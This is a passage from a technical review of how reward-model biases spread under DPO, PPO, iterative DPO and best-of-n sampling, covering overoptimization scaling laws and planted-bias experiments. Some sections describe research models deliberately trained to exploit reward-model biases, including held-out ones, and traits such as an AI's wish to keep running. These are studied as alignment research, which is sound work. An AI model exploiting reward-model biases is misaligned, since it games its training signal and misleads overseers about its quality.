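Deterministic labels also change the meaning of $\beta$. DPO's derivation assumes that raters choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so an answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time. When a reward model labels the pairs, the same answer wins every time. If the policy can rank all the pairs correctly, it can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between implicit rewards. How wide the gaps become depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. Doubling every reward-model score would not change DPO's labels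 or best-of-n's choices, but it would make PPO optimize more strongly. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce very different amounts of optimization in DPO and PPO.

Random labels can restore the missing information. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a procedure in which the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one only with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. With a gap of 0.01 points, the label is almost a coin flip, and with a gap of five points, the higher-scoring answer is chosen 99.3% of the time. With labels like these, the KL-regularized optimum does minimize the DPO loss. However, the labels are noisy, because the lower-scoring answer will be the chosen one in some pairs.

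Even with labels of this kind, the outcome can depend on how often each pair appears, because a real policy isn't flexible enough to fit every pair separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers worth 1, 2 and 0 points and a very simple policy. When the data contained ten comparisons of each pair of answers, DPO made the two-point answer the most probable, at 48%. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the one-point and zero-point answers, the two-point answer became the least probable, at 21%, and the average reward fell below the base policy's. Choosing only the best and worst answers also changes which comparisons are common, since answers near the middle of the range hardly appear.

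Pairs with a larger reward gap do not always produce better policies. Xiao and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares answers, the results fluctuated or got worse. Of the six datasets whose training loss the researchers tracked, the one with these pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best policy, which suggests overfitting.

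The researchers then tried all 21 ways of pairing seven points in the score distribution. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% when the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer two below it. That was about 3 points higher than with the usual best-against-worst pairing. Moving the rejected answer up to one standard deviation above the mean reduced the win rate to 34.6%, so the policy learned little from pairs with very small score gaps.

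Their recommended recipe takes the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen answer, with $n$ as large as the budget allows. This improved the benchmark results up to a point. It would also spread a reward-model bias further, because the chosen answers come from best-of-n sampling. In the emoji example, 60% of the chosen answers would contain an emoji at $n=256$. The benchmark score adjusts for length but not for other features of style.

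### What a fixed dataset cannot correct

DPO can make a rare habit much more common than best-of-n sampling can. If 0.1% of the base policy's answers have a habit, the best of five answers will have it at most 0.5% of the time. But among 300,000 answers to 60,000 prompts, about 300 will have the habit, and DPO can generalize from the pairs that include them. Suppose that when only one answer in a pair has the habit, that answer is chosen nine times out of ten. If DPO could change only how often the policy shows this habit, training with $\beta = 0.25$ would raise its frequency from 0.1% to 87% of answers.

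The data must contain the habit, though. If the policy picks up a new habit during training as a side effect of learning something else, offline DPO, unlike PPO, does not score the answers that show it. This limits how far a bias can reinforce itself, but it also leaves undesirable side effects uncorrected.

Such side effects can occur because the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with three possible answers. The base policy gives the first two with equal probability and never gives the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time achieves the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities.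 PPO's KL penalty would rule this policy out, because the penalty is infinite for any policy that gives an answer the base policy never gives.

Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a reward model fitted to a set of comparisons is a solution of DPO on those comparisons, but that DPO has other solutions that PPO cannot reach. The proof assumes perfect optimization, so it shows which policies the DPO loss allows but not which ones training usually finds. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, though, DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

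Kim and colleagues describe the same freedom more generally. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss, scaling down the probabilities of all the answers in the dataset by a common factor and giving the freed probability to any other answers leaves the loss unchanged. When they trained a language model for one step on a single pair, the chosen answer and an answer similar in meaning to it became more probable, and the rejected answer became less probable. After a step on many pairs at once, many chosen answers became less probable, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this effect to similarities between answers in different pairs.

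Probabilities sum to 1, so when the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt both become less probable, other answers must become more probable. The reward model has not scored those answers. DPO may therefore change a policy's behavior in some ways that have no basis in the reward model's scores.

Xu and colleagues found some support for this in experiments on real data. They used DPO to train a version of Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human safety judgments, which raised its share of safe answers from 41.6% to 55.4%. The model had not learned from text like this, so they then tried fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe answers first. With that step added, 71.8% of its answers were safe after DPO. In a harder test, they used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. After one pass through the data, the model solved none of the test problems and often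 wrote meaningless code. These are older models, and the code result is an extreme case, but both experiments suggest that DPO works worse when its pairs are very different from what the model would write.

### Iterative DPO

In iterative DPO, the updated policy generates new answers after each round, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. In the version that *BEACON* (2025) uses as a baseline, the policy generates 16 answers per prompt in every round, and a prompt is dropped if all 16 get the same score. A habit that emerges in one round appears in the next round's data, where the reward model can favor or penalize it. This feedback is slower than in PPO because the policy trains on a whole dataset before the reward model scores its new answers.

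Developers often also make the latest policy the new reference policy. The effects of the rounds then compound, much as those of PPO's updates do without a KL penalty. If each round reaches the KL-regularized optimum, $m$ rounds give the optimum for a KL coefficient of $\beta/m$. A simplified linear model by Kim and colleagues gives the same result. In the emoji example with $\beta = 1$, four rounds would raise the emoji rate to 86%. If the original base policy remained the reference, the optimal emoji rate would stay at 23%.

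Xu and colleagues tested this approach on the safety task, using a learned reward model to label new answers and resetting the reference policy each round. The share of safe answers reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as with PPO (99.5%). However, on a helpfulness scale where a public comparison model scores zero, the policy scored -2.96 after four rounds, slightly below the original model's -2.62, while PPO reached +1.69.

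In a more recent experiment, Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and a Skywork reward model. They replaced the preferred answers in a public dataset with the highest-scoring samples from the model itself, trained it with DPO, then repeated the process with samples from the new policy. The second-round policy beat one trained on the original dataset in 58.6% of comparisons. They saw no sign of reward hacking, but their main measures were rewards and win rates, which can both rise while a stylistic habit spreads.

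### DPO and fine-tuning on the same scored answers

A replication of an Anthropic experiment compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same high-scoring answers. In the original experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model that exploits reward-model biases, so that researchers could practice detecting such behavior. They made up 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and for Python code with variable names in the wrong style. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on more than 500,000 synthetic documents that described these biases as real findings. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five.

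*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B. The model first read the same documents, then wrote six answers to each prompt. For four of them, the researchers told it to maximize the reward model's score and wrote the start of its reasoning, which was a plan to exploit the biases. The other two were ordinary answers. The score came from a language model acting as a classifier, not from a trained reward model. The classifier identified which of the listed biases could apply to an answer and which the answer exploited. The score was the number of biases on both lists, with no credit for general quality.

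The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained the model with DPO. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on the high-scoring answers alone. They tested for five trained and five held-out biases, with 100 prompts per bias.

DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. Supervised fine-tuning increased exploitation of the trained biases less than DPO did, and it reduced exploitation of the held-out biases.

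Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filtering caused the drop. They tried to remove every example in which a held-out bias could apply or did apply. If the classifier was better at detecting that an answer exploited a bias than that it could have, the filter would have left in some examples where the bias could apply but the answer didn't exploit it. For example, if a held-out bias favors color words in Spanish answers, the filter might remove the Spanish answers with color words but miss some without them. Fine-tuning on the remaining Spanish answers would then teach the model to leave color words out.

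The same examples do much less harm in DPO. Neither the chosen nor the rejected answer contains the color word, so its absence doesn't distinguish them. The chosen answer exploits other biases, while the rejected one usually exploits none. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the model learned from this contrast to exploit whatever biases apply, including held-out ones.

The way they generated the answers may have strengthened the contrast. Many pairs probably contained one answer written to exploit biases and one ordinary answer, so DPO could pick up any trait that distinguished the two kinds. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem with pairs whose answers come from the same two generator models. During training, the policy's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected answers differed by about 27% from its accuracy on judge-labeled pairs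 from a larger pool of models. The paper attributes this to systematic differences between the two generators that are unrelated to the intended preference.

Supervised fine-tuning does not always suppress held-out biases. In the original experiment, the rate at which the model exploited them, measured over answers in which they could apply, rose from 20% to 34% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate for trained biases rose from 21% to 33%. Reinforcement learning then raised the rates to 45% for held-out biases and 37% for trained ones. The increase in held-out biases after supervised fine-tuning is compatible with the filtering explanation if the original filter was more accurate, but the two experiments also used different models and test prompts.

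The spread to held-out biases also depends on the documents, which had told the model what reward models supposedly like. When Marks and colleagues left the documents out, their model exploited biases much less. Ordinary DPO on a reward model's labels doesn't include such documents, so the exploitation might not spread to biases that are missing from the pairs. Even with the documents, Llama's general tendency to please reward models was limited. When a news article in the prompt described a new reward-model bias, training made Llama only slightly more likely to follow it than to follow a similar preference attributed to someone else. Training increased that difference by 11 percentage points in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

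## What overoptimization scaling laws say about the methods

An overoptimization scaling law is a formula that predicts the gold reward from the amount of optimization, and sometimes from the size of the reward model or its training data. Such laws exist for best-of-n sampling, PPO, DPO and methods related to DPO. Using them to compare the methods requires a fair measure of how much optimization each one applies.

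### A reward model in the role of the raters

Most later work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Fitting precise curves to human judgments would have taken too many comparisons, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a GPT-3-style policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the base policy's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

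The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a gold score of -0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The smooth curves appear only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

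### Two formulas for the gold reward

Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. A large $\beta$ means the gold reward falls away quickly. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right very close to the base policy.

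Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In practice, pushing the gold reward past its peak and back down to the base policy's level is much harder with best-of-n than with PPO. Suppose $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.25$. The gold reward then peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt, and returns to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. In PPO without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root $d$ grew roughly in proportion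 to the steps. By the RL formula, a run that continues for 2.7 times as many steps as it needed to reach the peak ends up no better than the base policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted all sizes. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't have the effect of using four times as many comparisons, and made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one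 because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions and rewarded for meeting written criteria. Its gold score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that policies trained on the verdicts of language-model judges made early gains that later reversed, and noted that reporting only the best checkpoint hides these reversals.

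However, an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n never overoptimizes against a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward.

Gao and colleagues also used the RL formula to predict the effect of training a fresh reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, splitting a run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold reward by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d \ln k$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimization.

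### Lost quality is not the same as a spreading bias

These laws measure lost quality. They do not measure how far any particular bias has spread.

Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the constants helps show why. If a proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, but the true reward still rises with the proxy score. They link this loss to $\alpha$, where it appears as a gap between the slopes of the proxy and gold curves. They attribute most of $\beta$ to the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy could learn to reward length without limit, and optimization would then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

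The emoji bonus from the earlier example behaves like noise. Average quality under best-of-n stays nearly linear in $d$, so the fitted $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ would be near zero. The reward model would look safe to optimize against even as emojis spread to most answers.

A bias that the 6-billion-parameter gold model shared with its proxies would not have shown up as lost quality at all.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

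Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward instead, the two looked similar, although PPO's gold reward was lower at first and later peaked higher than best-of-n's.

The first result is possible because, in practice, PPO training falls short of the KL-regularized optimum, which has the highest possible proxy reward at its KL divergence. It falls short partly because it also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues' main runs used no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward discouraged such changes.

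Suppose a policy writes "for example" half the time and "for instance" the other half, and drifts during training until it always writes "for example". If the reward model scores both phrases equally, the reward does not change, but the KL divergence rises by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Ten independent drifts of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,024, which selects very strongly for reward.

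A targeted change can produce little KL divergence from the base policy. Raising the share of answers with an emoji from 10% to 90%, and changing nothing else, produces a divergence of 1.76 nats. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, but in the emoji example it raises the share only to 34%. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base policy can therefore have very different bias rates.

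Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, but many papers still do so. Aminian and colleagues, for instance, cite work in which best-of-n often had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. This result shows that best-of-n often stays closer to the base policy for the same win rate, but doesn't show that it transmits less bias.

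*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) plotted performance against KL divergence for online (on-policy) and offline methods on four datasets. Online methods generally did better at a given KL divergence, but that result is open to the objection above. Their peak performance was also higher on every task, and this comparison doesn't depend on using KL divergence as the horizontal axis.

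KL divergence works better for comparing versions of one method. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), several offline loss functions reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences.

Proxy reward is often a better scale for comparing methods, as long as they all use the same reward model. They are all meant to increase it, and it isn't affected by drift that the reward model ignores. In the emoji example, best-of-16 and the KL-regularized optimum have nearly the same emoji rate at equal average reward. But equal proxy reward does not guarantee equal bias or quality, since one policy's reward may come from better content and another's from more emojis.

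### DPO and related methods

DPO trains without a separate reward model, so it is not obvious that it should follow a law of this kind. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of the KL coefficient. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

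All three methods overoptimized, with performance rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. When the KL coefficient was small, performance usually peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two.

The RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The fit therefore confirms that DPO's win rate peaks, but does not show whether DPO overoptimizes like PPO or like best-of-n.

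The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately and the largest was the most resistant, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely mattered. The results probably differ because DPO computes its implicit reward from the policy's own probabilities, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues changed the size of the policy but kept the reward model the same.

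Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of new answers. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models that stayed closer to the base policy. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the base policy. If so, a larger KL coefficient may make DPO change a policy less while making length a larger part of that change. The measurement doesn't show how much longer the answers became, though. Penalizing length changed the curves but did not stop overoptimization.

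Humans labeled these pairs, so any length bias came from the dataset. Labels from a reward model enter the DPO loss the same way, but the experiment does not show where the peak would be with those labels.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline methods degrade more than online ones because offline regularization uses only answers from a fixed dataset. This explanation would fit the DPO loss, which does not directly constrain the probabilities of answers outside the dataset.

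### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the base policy, the achievable gain in gold reward scales roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

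Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only a share $p$ of these answers suits any given prompt. They prove that the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL budget sets the first limit. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ by $g$ takes at least $g^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats of KL divergence, so a budget of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

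The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. Even if the comparisons reveal the best of these answers, the gain is limited because the best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. Noisy labels don't change this upper limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of it.

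In practice, the KL budget should grow like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can increase by about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n with large $n$, the KL divergence is about $\ln n - 1$, so the best $n$ should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Suppose that $p=0.01$. With 30,000 comparisons, the rule gives a budget of 5.7 nats, or about 800 samples per prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, it gives 8.0 nats, or about 8,000 samples, but the achievable gain rises by only 18%. These figures illustrate how the budget grows. They can't be used to set it for a particular system, because nobody knows $p$ and the theory does not specify the constant factors.

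To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy and found the $n$ that gave the highest average gold reward.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A formula with $\ln M$ instead of its square root explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fit better. The pattern also held when simulated rater noise flipped about a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 answers to approximate the KL-regularized optimum.

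The fits concern the height of the peak. The advice on where to stop comes from the theory, which caps the achievable gain but doesn't predict how fast gold reward falls when a policy goes too far. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and used no human preferences. Applying their budget to PPO is especially risky because some of PPO's KL divergence can come from drift that the reward model ignores. If half of a run's 8 nats come from such drift, the run has used much less of the information in the comparisons than best-of-n has at 8 nats.

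The law also treats whatever produces the labels as the truth, so if the raters share a bias, a larger dataset would justify optimizing harder toward that bias.

### Benchmarks predict best-of-n better than PPO

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores a good answer above bad ones. They rarely measure a full overoptimization curve first. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied how well benchmark accuracy predicts the results of optimization, using 14 public reward models and math problems, where correctness can serve as the gold reward.

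They summarized each reward model's overoptimization in one number,

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are best-of-n curves fitted to the gold and proxy rewards. A $\gamma$ of zero means that the two curves coincide. This number correlated strongly with the accuracy of policies optimized by best-of-64, and also with that of PPO-trained policies ($r^2$ above 0.7).

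Benchmarks varied much more in how well they predicted $\gamma$. The math test in RewardBench compares correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones from GPT-4, and its scores had almost no correlation with $\gamma$ ($r^2$ of 0.03 or less). The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written solutions averaged 407. A small OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% on this test but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in more detail. It had apparently learned to prefer short answers, and it gave the worst best-of-64 result of all 14 models. Tests with several correct and incorrect answers from many language models predicted $\gamma$ far better, with $r^2$ up to 0.94.

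A strict accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one, predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results less well. Kim, Kang and colleagues say this is because best-of-n depends on precise ranking, while PPO needs a stable learning signal. The table shows some of their results for one policy, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, as the share of 500 math problems solved.

| Reward model | Best-of-64 | PPO |
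|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Eurus-7B | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| OpenAssistant-1.4B | 26.2% | 26.0% |

The Skywork model beat Eurus by more than 20 points under best-of-64 and by 0.2 points under PPO. Noise probably explains part of the weaker correlation for PPO, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points and all the PPO scores are within 4.2 points of each other.

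Theory also gives a reason to expect best-of-n and reinforcement learning to differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. This fits the vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues described, because a PPO policy learns very slowly from a reward model that ranks answers perfectly but gives them almost equal scores.

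The language model that a reward model is trained from matters for PPO too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on its benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n performance. The scores were a useful signal for PPO, but a high-scoring reward model could still produce a much worse policy if the two came from different model families. A developer using PPO therefore can't simply pick the reward model at the top of the leaderboard, even if quality is the only aim.

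## Experiments that compare the methods directly

Overoptimization laws describe quality, but two experiments measured bias rates. In each, researchers deliberately created a bias and tested several methods. Zhang and colleagues planted the bias in a reward model. In *Alignment Tampering*, the bias starts in the policy, whose better answers tend to contain an irrelevant word that the reward model learns to favor.

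### A planted preference for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and deleted every sample with bold text or lists. They added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labeled as the better one. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 similar pairs per format.

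A small number of planted pairs was enough to bias the reward model. Without any, it scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding 0.14% list pairs, about 100 at most, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 1.4% raised it to 79.5%. For bold text, the figure rose from 57.5% with no planted pairs to 66% with 0.35% and 88% with 0.7%. For the main comparison, the researchers planted 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs together. The resulting reward model scored the version with bold text higher in 83% of test pairs and the version with a list higher in 80%.

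The policy was Llama-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning only. It used bold text in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27.0%. For offline DPO, the researchers paired the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. For iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and reset the reference policy after each round. They also trained the policy with a standard PPO recipe.

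Offline DPO raised the share of answers with bold text to 4.2%, PPO to 22.7% and iterative DPO to 26.9%. For lists, the figures were 44.8%, 46.9% and 55.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods, which keep sampling from the updated policy, exploit a reward model's biases more than offline methods do. The evidence is strong for bold text but mixed for lists, where the 2-point gap between PPO and offline DPO could be due to chance because there were at most about 2,800 test prompts.

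Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling on a different base policy, Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B-it, which already used bold text and lists heavily. As $n$ grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. They also trained this policy with offline DPO against the same reward models. In the version of the paper published in 2025, the plot of the DPO results extends to about 65% for bold text and 70% for lists, so DPO probably spread both formats further than best-of-n did.

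The planted pairs don't account for the whole increase, because even the reward model trained without them made both formats more common, under both best-of-n and DPO. That model had almost no preference for lists when nothing else differed, so lists probably became more common because they tended to accompany other features it rewarded.

### A policy whose better answers mention "AI"

*Alignment Tampering* used GPT-4.1-mini to write accurate, safe answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" and unhelpful or harmful answers that did not mention it. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give either kind with about equal probability when the prompt contained "can you". The resulting policy mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to such prompts and in 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

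GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. In 41.2% of pairs, only the chosen answer contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it doesn't favor the word itself. Pairs picked by twenty human raters showed a similar pattern, with figures of 36.1% and 1.3%.

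A reward model trained on these pairs scored answers for PPO and best-of-n, while DPO used the pairs directly. PPO and DPO raised the share of answers with "AI" from 19% to 100%. Best-of-n raised it from 20% at $n=1$ to 60% at $n=16$.

A control experiment showed that these increases did not require the phrase "can you". When the researchers trained a policy to mix the two kinds of answers on all prompts, best-of-n sampling raised the word's frequency from 45.4% to 65.0% at $n=2$ and 97.2% at $n=16$. The best-of-2 formula, $T_2 = p(1-p)(2w-1)$, implies that answers with the word won about 90% of comparisons with answers that lacked it.

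The link between the word "AI" and answer quality mattered more. In one control, answers with "AI" were only slightly better than those without it, and best-of-16 raised the word's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, its frequency did not rise.

The word became more common under best-of-n even with the four external reward models that tended to score it lower in paired tests. Skywork's reward model, for example, scored answers with the word 4.5 points lower on average in those tests, but 31 points higher among the policy's own samples, where the answers with the word were much better.

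Best-of-n also made nine other traits more common, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and an AI's desire to keep itself running. For each one, the researchers built a new policy that linked the trait to good answers.

Most of these results therefore concern a bias in the policy. To isolate the reward model's contribution, the researchers used two "clean" policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, that they had fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. Best-of-n with an external reward model did not make "AI" more common in these policies' answers, which suggests that the word was not linked to quality in those answers. The researchers then trained reward models on the biased pairs from the earlier experiment and used PPO to optimize the clean policies against these reward models. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the word's frequency had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from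 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

These increases are much smaller than the rise from 19% to 100%. If the researchers used their usual 500 test prompts, the increase for Llama could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show exactly how much the policy contributed to the original result, because the clean policies are smaller models and the checkpoints with the best answers may not be the most biased.

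The researchers also mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. When 5% of the pairs were biased, best-of-n amplified the word "AI" about as much as with the original dataset. Zhang and colleagues produced a strong preference with less than 1% biased pairs, perhaps because their pairs differed only in formatting, whereas a reward model could also predict the labels of the "AI" pairs from quality.

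### The bias rates side by side

The last column of the table shows how many times larger the odds of the feature became. Bold text, at 0.37%, and lists, at 27%, would be hard to compare in percentage points because a common feature can gain many points from a modest change in odds.

| Study | Base policy | Feature | Method | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Bold | Offline DPO | 0.37% | 4.2% | 12 |
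| | | | PPO | 0.37% | 22.7% | 79 |
| | | | Iterative DPO | 0.37% | 26.9% | 99 |
| | | Lists | Offline DPO | 27.0% | 44.8% | 2.2 |
| | | | PPO | 27.0% | 46.9% | 2.4 |
| | | | Iterative DPO | 27.0% | 55.6% | 3.4 |
| | Llama-3-8B-it | Bold | Best-of-n | 42.8% | 51.9% | 1.4 |
| | | Lists | Best-of-n | 57.1% | 64.4% | 1.4 |
| *Alignment Tampering* | Qwen2.5-7B, word linked to quality | "AI" | PPO | 19% | 100% | – |
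| | | | DPO | 19% | 100% | – |
| | | | Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% | 6 |
| | Same, with a weaker link | "AI" | Best-of-16 | 11.0% | 33.2% | 4.0 |
| | Qwen3-4B, clean | "AI" | PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% | 2.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B, clean | "AI" | PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% | 1.4 |

The table suggests that best-of-n transmits the least bias, offline DPO more, and PPO and iterative DPO the most. But only part of this ranking comes from comparisons on the same base policy. *Alignment Tampering* doesn't show whether PPO or DPO transmits more bias, since both reached 100%.

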